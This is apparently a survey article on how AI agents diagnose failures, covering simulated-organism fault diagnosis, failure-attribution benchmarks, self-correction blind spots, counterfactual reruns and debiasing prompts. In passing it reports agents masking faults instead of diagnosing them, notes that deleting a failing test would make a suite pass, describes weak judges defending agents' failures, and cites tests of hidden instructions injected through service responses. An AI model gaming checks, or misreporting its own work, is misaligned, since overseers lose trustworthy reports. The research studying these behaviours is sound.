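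Agents' searches failed in different ways on two bugs in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The report on the first bug stressed how the servers vote, so agents often searched only the folder of voting code. The faulty file was outside that folder, so no keyword search within it could find the file. This fits early commitment well. On the second bug, successful and failed runs both opened the right log file early. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception" and found the decisive error. The failed runs read particular lines or searched for messages about elections, and never saw the error. They had neither stopped early nor misread it.

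### Repairing a fault without finding it

In most of these studies, nobody knows what an agent would have seen if it had run a different test. Simulated systems remove that problem. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that generates artificial organisms, and the same team used that environment for the gene-network experiments in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*.

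Each organism has 20 genes that influence one another, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault makes at least one trait abnormal. Either a gene is stuck at high or low activity, or a signal is always on. The agent can raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals, and see how the traits respond. It has up to 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with a few to spare. It must then commit to a diagnosis before trying a repair, so it can't find a repair by trial and error and work backwards to a cause. All the names are invented, so a model can't answer from what it knows of biology.

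In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 first blocked genes in groups of five to narrow down the fault, then tested them one at a time. After 21 experiments it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. When it blocked G012, every trait returned to normal. The real fault, which the agent never identified, was that G018 was stuck low, and blocking G012 had compensated for it.

Gogleva and colleagues ran seven models on 60 organisms each, for a total of 420 sessions. On the 20 medium-difficulty organisms, Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 and diagnosed 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also repaired all 20 but diagnosed 35%, and GPT-5.1 repaired 40% and diagnosed 15%. Every model scored higher on repair than on diagnosis, although the gap could be due to chance for the weakest models.

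Part of the gap exists because repair is easier than diagnosis, since several interventions may bring a trait back to normal but only one diagnosis is right. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects repaired 70% of these organisms and correctly diagnosed 10%. Opus 4.6 diagnosed far more than that, and a blind guess would be right only about 2% of the time. So the agents' failure to diagnose the organisms with so much evidence available is more striking than their ability to repair what they can't explain.

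### What the agents did with their evidence

If agents committed too early, those that ran more experiments should have diagnosed better. Models that ran more experiments on average, from 7.4 for GPT-4o to 24.1 for Opus 4.6, did tend to diagnose better. But within each model the advantage disappeared. Sessions with more experiments than that model's median had an accuracy of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for sessions with fewer. This is why the correlation in the blood cancer study should be read with caution.

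Gogleva and colleagues report in *LUCA* a few clear cases of an agent committing to a cause without evidence. In 3 of its 60 sessions, GPT-4.1 gave a diagnosis without running any experiments, which no other model did. None of those diagnoses received credit.

In 53 of the 60 organisms, agents could have identified the true fault from the first readings or by experiment. In the other 7, no experiment could exclude every rival fault. Of the 53, only the true fault fitted the first readings in 14, while in 39 rivals also fitted but experiments could exclude all of them. Accuracy was 0.31 in the 14 organisms without rivals and 0.30 in the 39 with rivals, so competition between similar faults doesn't explain the errors.

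Gogleva and colleagues checked how well the agents chose tests for the 43 organisms with at least one rival explanation that an experiment could exclude. The agents chose discriminating tests 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is small for agents that could have chosen each test by its expected information gain.

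Even so, agents ran at least one discriminating test before their diagnosis in 91% of these sessions. That requires no skill, since ten experiments chosen at random would include one about 88% of the time. Accuracy in the sessions with such a test was still only 0.30. The agents had time to use the evidence, since they ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first discriminating result.

A single discriminating test may rule out only one of several possible causes, so it may not settle the diagnosis. But agents also did badly when they ran exactly the right test. A signal that is always on can look like a gene that is stuck high. Switching on the suspected signal tells them apart, because nothing should change if it was already on. In the 56 sessions where a signal was at fault, agents ran this test 36 times before committing to a diagnosis. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit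 for its diagnosis, and it got half credit for naming the right signal but the wrong type of fault.

Misreading and anchoring can be hard to tell apart, as one trajectory shows. The agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three different ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, though no single result was decisive. The agent ran more experiments, named G008 anyway and repaired the organism. After committing, it happened to run an experiment that clearly contradicted G008, with a reading of 0.60 where a fault in G008 would give 0.79. The agent may have anchored on G008, but it is equally possible that it never calculated what a fault there would produce and so had no reason to find the results surprising.

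### Where the reasoning breaks down

Gogleva and colleagues tried to separate early commitment from misreading of evidence with probes, short questions that gave the models varying amounts of help. In the first probe, the model saw two candidate faults, the reading each predicted and the reading observed in a single experiment, and said which fault the result supported. On 69 informative results, six of the seven models made no mistakes and the seventh, DeepSeek V3, was right 97% of the time.

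The researchers then gave each model one of the two faults as its working hypothesis and asked whether to keep or revise it. When the result contradicted the hypothesis, six models always revised it and DeepSeek V3 did so 94% of the time. A model that kept its hypothesis regardless of the evidence would have failed this test. However, models may abandon a hypothesis supplied to them more easily than one they have defended over 20 steps of their own reasoning.

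Models did worse when the result was uninformative. On 43 items the two faults predicted almost the same reading, so the right answer was that the result didn't distinguish between them. Models with no working hypothesis gave that answer only 30 to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer. As with the medical questions that had the correct option removed, they chose an answer when they should have said that none of the options was supported.

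For the last probes, the researchers took the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms and cut it off before the diagnosis. All seven models read the same records, nearly all from Opus 4.6. In the first version, the model received two candidate faults and each fault's predictions for every experiment in the record. In the second, it received the two faults without the predictions. In the third, it received no candidates and was asked to name the fault.

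| Model | Two faults, predictions supplied | Two faults, no predictions | Open question | Diagnosis in its own session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
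| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

When the models were given predictions of what each fault would produce, their accuracy was 0.88 to 1.00. Without the predictions, it fell to 0.51 to 0.74, where guessing between two faults would give 0.50. The decisive result was equally deep in the record in both cases, so the models could find it, but they couldn't reliably predict what each fault would produce.

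The contrast may exaggerate the weakness. A model that has the predictions only needs to compare two columns of numbers with a third, which takes no understanding of the organism. Without them, it has to infer how 20 genes interact from a median of 22 experiments, and it had only 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand words, in which to answer. The gap might be much smaller for a model with more room to reason. A lack of predictions also can't explain why Qwen 3.5 did better on the open question than when choosing between two faults.

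The last two columns show that diagnosis also depended on how well the models gathered evidence. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms in its own sessions but 37% from the records it was given, and GPT-5.1 went from 12% to 42%. Opus 4.6, which had produced nearly all the records, scored 0.58 in both cases. The weaker models gathered poor evidence and also used evidence poorly, while Opus 4.6 struggled mainly with using it.

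### Testing a cause in both directions

Agents diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time when they had pushed the faulty component both up and down before committing to a diagnosis, but only 4% of the time when they had pushed it in one direction. They never correctly named a component they hadn't tested. This ordering held for all seven models.

One test can leave the agent unsure whether a gene is at fault or merely influences the trait, so it might help to run the opposite test and compare the results. If the gene is stuck high, raising it further should change nothing, but lowering it should have an effect. If it is stuck low, the reverse should happen. Restoring the old configuration file and then putting the edit back applies the same method.

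But the pattern doesn't prove that testing in both directions causes success. An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it again, so the correct suspicion may come before the second test. The comparison also depends on knowing which component was at fault, which the agent doesn't know. It can't test all 20 genes in both directions, because that would take 40 experiments and it has 31.

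Agents can switch signals on but not off, so no session with a faulty signal could enter the successful group. This accounts for little of the gap, because leaving those sessions out would raise the accuracy for one-direction testing only to about 6%. An experiment that randomly assigned some agents to test the cause they most suspect both ways, and gave the others the same number of experiments to use freely, could show whether testing both ways itself helps.

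### Which explanation fits better?

The results from the simulated organisms favour misreading, specifically a failure to work out what each cause predicts. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more realistic faults, had largely similar findings. It examined agents that diagnose failures in microservices, applications made of many small programs that call one another. Two of the researchers independently labelled what went wrong in 154 failed runs of one scaffold, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5. A run could have several labels.

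| What went wrong | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread which side of a call was at fault | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Blamed the loudest symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Never checked the relevant resource, such as memory | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Misreading evidence was much more common than sticking to an early hypothesis. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, averaging 38 rounds of tool calls versus 31 for Sonnet and 51 versus 43 for Qwen. If agents failed because they stopped too soon, failed runs should be shorter. Still, an agent can spend a long run pursuing one idea, and hard faults take longer whatever the agent does. The labellers also knew the true cause, which made misreadings easier to spot.

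Sonnet misread evidence less often than Qwen, although misreading accounts for a higher percentage of its failures. Each model diagnosed 500 faults, and Sonnet failed on half as many as Qwen. Sonnet misread the direction of a call in 43 failed runs, and Qwen did so in 64. The difference was proportionally larger for clinging to an early hypothesis (14 runs for Sonnet, 36 for Qwen) and for neglecting the relevant resource (17 and 66). If this comparison is typical, stronger models gather evidence better and drop bad hypotheses more readily, and misreading makes up a growing share of their remaining errors.

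The scaffold, the program around the model, can also cause early commitment by itself. With the same Qwen model, Lu and colleagues found that a scaffold that answered as soon as it could averaged 6 rounds and named the right service in 46.6% of cases, while one that let the agent keep investigating averaged 45 rounds and reached 79.2%. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, but it would be unfair to blame the model for stopping early if the scaffold ended the search.

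Broader surveys of trajectories find both faults but can't show which came first. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents built on three models doing scientific tasks. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of trajectories and stated hypotheses without testing them in 53%. In only 26% of trajectories, they revised a belief because a result contradicted it. Some of this behaviour must be harmless, since an agent whose first belief is right has nothing to revise. The agents ignored evidence most often in routine procedures with known steps, where they did so in 82% of trajectories.

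An agent's answer may also never have depended on the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests for this by removing or reversing the data that support the expected answer. Agents built on Claude often noticed the change but kept their original answer, and they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after the supporting data were removed. An agent debugging ordinary software could do the same if it saw many similar failures in training. The simulated organisms use invented names, so agents can't rely on prior knowledge of them. We can therefore learn little from those results about how often prior knowledge overrides evidence in real work.

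Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these studies. The exact figures for the simulated organisms may change, because Gogleva and colleagues have fixed problems in the environment that affected some results. Of these studies, only *DistDebug-Bench* reports results for named models from late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, compared with 59.5% for the older GPT-5.2-Codex with the same scaffold.

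GPT-6 Astra made an average of 9 tool calls per run, while GPT-5.5 made 22 and found slightly less. One call can contain several commands, so this isn't an exact measure of effort, but taking fewer steps evidently didn't hurt the newer model's results. It mentioned 83.3% of the faulty functions in its written explanations, but then named a smaller share of the faulty blocks. In some cases, it probably looked at the right code and blamed something else.

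GPT-6 Astra, too, still has trouble finding the evidence. When the report had no stack trace (a list of the code running at the moment of failure), the model found 94.8% of the blocks if the report named the faulty function, but 65.6% if it named neither the function nor its file. The count of late recoveries can't show whether GPT-6 Astra commits too early, because 103 of those 124 runs used a scaffold that Jiang and colleagues paired with two older models in their main comparison.

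## How accurately do models explain failed runs, and how can an explanation be checked?

An agent that considers several causes of a failure must eventually choose one. Researchers test this ability with failure attribution, a task in which a model reads the trajectory of a failed run and identifies the step that made it fail, and often the type of mistake. They call a step decisive if a correct action there would have made the run succeed. The log of a failed run can't show this, because the corrected run never took place, so researchers have had to find other ways to decide which answers are right.

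### Scores and answer keys

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Several people read each log separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one agent and one step as the cause of the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best accuracy of 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

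Later methods did better. *RAFFLES* (2025) describes a judge model that reconsiders its answer after other models evaluate its reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4, it found the right step in 51.59% of the shorter runs and 27.59% of the longer ones, compared with previous bests of 38.10% and 18.20%. A bigger model doesn't reliably help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), commercial models that simply read the log were only modestly better on the longer runs than much smaller open models.

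Some of the models' apparent mistakes are due to problems with the benchmark's labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and judged the label doubtful in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. In nine, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. However, the reviewers had compared the models' answers with the labels, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that the models had missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a type of failure that the labels can't record because they must name an agent. In 45% of the benchmark's longer runs, a content filter crashed the run and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

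*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor from 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of mistake. To make each one, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step and inserted one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the result only if the run then failed. Because the researchers know which error they planted, the answer key is more reliable than one that depends on someone's reading of a log. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make themselves, and *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

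For *AgentRx*, researchers annotated 115 failed runs by hand, marking the first error in each that the agent could not recover from. Their method turns tool descriptions and company policies into checks, such as "do not delete data without user confirmation", and applies each only at the steps where it is relevant. A judge model then receives a list of the violations with the evidence for each. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that the method located the failure 23.6 percentage points more accurately than prompting a model alone, and improved the naming of the cause by 22.9%.

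*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into three questions about a run, which are whether anything went wrong, where it went wrong, and what type of mistake it was. Two AI models labelled 1,821 runs of text games, shopping and similar tasks, and a human expert settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 answered the first question correctly 94% of the time, but a model that always answered "yes" would probably have scored nearly as well, because the researchers had selected runs for the failures in them. When told where the failure was, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of mistake 56% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-32B did so 45% of the time. These two models, which are now old, each got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the runs.

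Scores should also be compared with a simple baseline. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run. In their data, it was right 67 to 96% of the time. Most of these failures were omissions, in which a customer-service agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. By convention, the label for an omission goes at or near the end of the run. They found that only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that put the goal out of reach, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance.

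Most of these failures can't clearly be traced to a particular step, because the agent could have finished the job from where it stopped.

### Do models overlook their own mistakes?

In these benchmarks, a model usually judges a run it had no part in. An agent whose actions have failed has to judge its own run, and models seem to be worse at that, at least with small errors.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error when it comes from the user and when it appears in their own output. It reports a 64.5% "blind spot" across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, meaning that they often corrected the user's error but not the identical one in their own output. The researchers planted these errors. For mistakes the models made themselves, the method could show only that the models had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3 to 10.8%. The true share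 may be much higher, but the 64.5% figure isn't an estimate of it.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version of the comparison. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, presented as a user message, tool output or a memory entry. Adding the copy raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the rise was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected arithmetic errors that appeared only in its own reasoning, but rejected 87% of them when a copy was presented as a memory entry. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%.

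Part of this effect arises because the added copy sits next to the request to check and so points the model to the sentence in question, whoever the claim is attributed to. When Chen and colleagues set the copy apart with brackets or tags but gave it no source, they got some of the improvement, and naming a source added the rest. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so relabelling exposed errors more than it improved final answers. Leaving the mistake unmentioned is still a problem for an agent, because the false sentence stays in its context.

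Models trained to reason at length were less affected. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, rejected 77% of the errors in its own reasoning, and this rate did not change significantly in any of the other versions. Perhaps the blind spot is shrinking, but the experiment included only two such models, both small.

No model in these experiments had to explain a whole failed run, so the case for having someone else read the log is partly an extrapolation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a fresh session because of the blind spot, but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. In a fresh session the work is no longer presented as the model's own, but the same model may well misread it in the same way.

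A separate model that judges an agent's failure can also be too lenient. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests models that decide whether the agent or the task was to blame for a failed software job. The weaker models blamed the task too often and gave plausible defences of the agent. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement).

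### How agents use their own checks

Luo, Wei and colleagues studied ten command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026). For each run, model judges found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution and recorded the result of the agent's own checks on it. The researchers rebuilt that point in a fresh environment by replaying the agent's commands, then ran the official grader to find out whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

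In one example, the agent had written a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent checked the script, it got an error message that no database called "db:5432" existed. The script had treated the port number as part of the name, and the agent rewrote that part of the script and checked again.

| What the researchers measured | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
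| Agent found an error when the solution was wrong | 61.43% | 48.92–71.52% |
| Solution was wrong when the agent reported an error | 92.65% | 85.47–98.69% |
| Solution was right when the check found no error | 51.52% | – |
| Agent repaired an error it had correctly detected | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

When an agent checks its work and finds an error, it should trust that result. It should trust a check that finds no error much less, because only about half of the solutions that passed were correct. Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that agents noticed and fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions.

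Although half the repairs failed, the work agents did after their first solution raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points. The figures don't show why those repairs failed. An agent may have misdiagnosed the error, or understood it but lacked the skill or time to fix it. Repair success had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy across the ten agents, but the two would rise together anyway because each successful repair also counts towards final accuracy.

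*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

### What a log can't show

Suppose a judge reads the log of a failing test suite and blames the agent's edit. The edit came before the failure, but so did everything else in the log. To know whether the edit caused the failure, the judge would have to know whether the tests would have failed without it.

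Counting how often something appears in the logs of failed runs doesn't show that it caused the failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of tests in which hidden instructions are meant to make an agent do something unsafe. The instructions reached the agent in a response from a service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the test tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then compared the odds of success for attacks delivered this way with the odds for other attacks, adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour. The odds ratio was 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

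Sometimes the log doesn't contain the cause. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines commands that software alters on their way from the model to the tool. The log records the command the model sent but not the one the tool received. A judge that read the logs attributed 97 of 102 failures to the model, often wrongly.

### Rerunning with one change

The way out is to run the missing experiment. In an executed counterfactual, someone reruns the task with the suspected cause changed, to see whether the failure goes away. For the failing test suite, it would go like this:

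1. Restore the files, the software environment and the agent's conversation to how they were just before the edit.
2. Make two sets of copies. In one, leave the old configuration file in place. In the other, repeat the agent's original edit.
3. Let the same agent continue from there, several times in each set.
4. Compare how often the runs fail.

If 9 of 10 runs fail with the edit and 1 of 10 without it, the edit caused most of the failures. If about half fail in both sets, an unreliable test is a more likely cause. The runs that repeat the original edit are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can tell whether a repair worked or the retry passed by chance.

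Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run and proposes one action to replace the agent's own at some step. The same agent then continues $n$ times from the replacement and $n$ times from its original action. If $S_{\text{new}}$ and $S_{\text{old}}$ of these continuations succeed, the score in percentage points is

$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

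Canale and Soulis call the continuations from the original action a placebo, and they set $n$ to five.

In one case, an agent in a simulated shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run took 44 steps and failed because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed a correction.

| Correction | Models that proposed it | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Score |
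|---|---|---|---|---|
| New e-mail at step 43 | 7 models | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| New e-mail at step 43 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Larger refund at step 42 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

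The last row shows why the placebo matters. When the agent restarted from step 42 with its original refund, it succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it then wrote a better e-mail. It succeeded less often with the proposed correction.

Five runs on each side is a small sample. Even if a correction made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 against 1 would turn up about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 3 against 0 about 17% of the time.

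Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored +51.3 points, GPT-6 Astra +42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 +36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. No difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. A scoring method without a placebo would have counted those successes as repairs.

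Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the same step as most of the other models. GPT-6 Astra came first in this ranking, which had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking by repair. A benchmark that scores agreement may therefore favour different models from one that scores working fixes.

The models in this test knew that the run had failed, which an agent in the middle of a task usually doesn't know. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the failing runs dropped from +45.2 in the first test to +30.6 in the second. Three other models that took both tests showed no significant change, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. That model tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent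 free to repeat its mistake later.

### Explanations that fail the test

*DoVer* uses reruns to reject explanations as well as confirm them. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes an explanation for each, and turns each explanation into an edit to the plan or to an instruction from the lead agent to another agent. It then restores the saved state and runs the edited version three times. Ma and colleagues count an explanation as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if, in at least two runs, the agents carry out the edit faithfully but still get hardly any closer to the goal.

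According to one explanation, a task failed because a browsing agent did not find a data file. The edit based on this explanation added an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened. The agent opened it again and the task still failed, so the explanation was wrong.

On two sets of harder tasks, the reruns validated only about 15% of the explanations and refuted 14 to 21%. Around 60% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the edit. In one case, the browsing agent had no way to jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system solved three cases that had been inconclusive. An inconclusive result therefore isn't evidence against the explanation, and an agent shouldn't drop a candidate cause because it couldn't carry out the test.

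The rule for "validated" has a weakness because it doesn't compare edited reruns with unedited ones. An agent that succeeds on half of its retries without any edit would have a 50% chance of passing at least two of three reruns, even if the edit had no effect.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that resembles a round of differential diagnosis. It picks a suspect step, patches it, replays the run and uses any change in the outcome as evidence for its final diagnosis. On all four of the paper's benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than the other methods tried with the same judge model.

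### Chance and imperfect copies

Language models don't always behave the same way, even at settings meant to make them do so. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems and reran each task from the beginning. The same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time. Plain reruns and two kinds of general feedback each repaired at most 6.90% of the failures in up to three attempts, so the systems must often have failed in a new way.

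Luan and colleagues record every response from the model and the tools so that they can keep the early part of a run the same when they rerun it. Their program replays these responses up to a chosen point, then lets the system continue live. This reproduced the same failure 80.78% of the time. A single targeted change at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures, about three times the rate of the best general method.

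Some failures have no turning point. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from a given point in a run with its chance of failing from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small models, it classes 13 as having a stretch in which failure became distinctly more likely. In five others, the agent seemed bound to fail from the start, and the remaining seven were too unstable to classify.

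Failures by stronger agents may be even harder to explain. Canale and Soulis tried to gather failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of the tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found three failures that the model repeated on fresh tries. When they replayed the model's original action, it succeeded 60 to 80% of the time. If an agent fails a task once and then passes it four times out of five, bad luck at a particular step may be the most accurate explanation available.

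The restored copy may also differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and restored each state five times. The copies of each state were identical byte for byte and behaved identically, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed a problem. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

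This finding motivated the reporting standard that Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed in November 2026. Under it, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should freeze a state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history and let the same agent continue. They can repair an earlier error, present the same words as coming from a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert a new error. They should also report a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs match the original when nothing is changed. The standard accepts a method that estimates causes without a rerun if it has been validated against cases with reruns.

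Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method, including *DoVer* and *REFLECT*, that reports such a certificate, and they haven't applied the standard themselves. Their test used a fixed script instead of a model, and the final grade never changed, so it is unclear how often an imperfect copy would lead to a wrong diagnosis. The full standard seems to take too much compute for everyday debugging, but the unedited rerun takes little and catches the worst mistakes.

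### Actions that can't be undone

Canale and Soulis could restore everything because their shop was a simulation. A real agent can't take back an e-mail or a refund. Luan and colleagues feed back recorded responses to avoid repeating the actions before the chosen point, but anything the agent does after that is live. They say their guarantee holds only if outside systems are also reset, isolated or restored.

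Changing the agent's history without making the same change to its environment is also risky. If someone deletes the mistaken edit from the conversation but not from the disk, the agent will find a changed file that it has no record of changing. It may then behave in ways that don't help explain the original failure.

An agent needs a sandbox, a test account or a copy of the database before it can run the experiment, and someone must have saved enough data to rebuild the state. Ma and colleagues couldn't rebuild it from the lists of messages in the published Who&When logs, so they had to run the tasks again to collect failures with saved states.

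### Several causes, and repairs that miss the cause

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when there are two faults. If the failure occurs only when both are present, as with the edit that required a newer library, whichever one the agent fixes first will look like the whole explanation. If either fault is enough to cause the failure, the run still fails after the agent fixes one, so the fixed fault seems not to be a cause. An agent that suspects both its edit and its environment should run all four combinations: neither fixed, each fixed alone, and both fixed.

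More than one agent can be responsible for a failure. In one run that Ma and colleagues describe, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. A better instruction or an honest report might have saved the attempt. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several plausible explanations for each failure. It attributes much of the earlier pessimism about models' ability to diagnose failures to benchmarks that allow only one explanation.

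A change can also prevent a failure without addressing its cause, as when agents repaired a simulated organism by blocking a healthy gene. Deleting the failing test would likewise make the suite pass. An edit may also work only because it gives the agent the answer, so Canale and Soulis strip free-text explanations from the replacement action before they run it. Their score gives credit for a working correction at any point in the run, and they don't claim that it identifies root causes.

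To check its explanation of a failure, an agent needs a test whose result would be different if another cause were responsible. For instance, if a wrong setting broke the test suite, a small script that reads only that setting should fail as well. Undoing the change that fixed the failure and seeing the failure return isn't enough, because this also happens when the change compensates for a fault without correcting it.

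### Does the same mistake recur?

An explanation such as "the agent forgets to save its results" is about more than one run, so it can be tested on other tasks. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *ProbeAgent*. After a failure, their system writes an explanation that includes the condition thought to trigger the mistake, then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition and change the rest. If the agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved the report, a sibling might have it query a database and save the result in another format. Before using a sibling, the system checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails.

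The same agent then attempts the sibling tasks, and a judge model checks whether the agent repeats its mistake. When there are at least three siblings, Huang and colleagues classify the mistake as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and as task-specific if it never recurs. Anything in between counts as weak evidence. They applied this method to 22 combinations of model and scaffold, gathered 1,244 explained failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions of recurring mistakes. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones.

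The threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because a sibling counts if the mistake appears in any of its attempts, and the system generally makes three per sibling. A mistake that the agent makes in only 30% of attempts would appear in about two thirds of siblings. With three siblings, it would be labelled "agent behaviour" about 73% of the time.

Recurrence also doesn't prove that the mistake caused the original failure, since an agent can have a harmless habit that shows up in every run, including successful ones. Rerunning the original task with the mistake corrected would help test whether it caused the failure. Results from the siblings indicate whether the lesson is worth remembering for other tasks.

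## Do debiasing prompts and structured investigation help models?

The simplest way to make a model consider several causes of a failure is to prompt it to do so. A scaffold can also keep a list of causes, use a separate prompt to challenge the leading one, and have the agent look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

When an approach like this improves diagnosis, the list may have kept the model from overlooking the right cause, the model may have benefited from extra computation, or the agent may have obtained evidence it would otherwise have lacked. The difference matters to anyone building an agent, because running the same prompt several times also provides extra computation, without a list of causes. Many experiments change all three at once.

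### Telling a model that it may be wrong

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, followed ChatGPT-4o's answers with a very short debiasing prompt, "Could you be wrong?" When asked a multiple-choice question about a made-up disease, ChatGPT chose a different answer even though "I don't know or cannot answer" was an option. After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disease seemed to be fictional. When asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people struggle to choose from a large selection, ChatGPT mentioned the evidence against the effect only after the follow-up.

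Hills ran each example more than ten times and got consistent results, but didn't measure accuracy. Every first answer in the demonstration was biased or incomplete, so the demonstration can't show what happens when the first answer is right. A model that finds a flaw whenever someone asks for one would do just as well on these examples, but it would also abandon correct diagnoses. An agent could still use the question safely if it treated the reply as new possible causes to test rather than as a correction.

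Warnings against particular biases have mixed effects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried them on three models from 2024.

| Kind of bias | Example | Effect of debiasing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in an opinion survey | +40.5 points |
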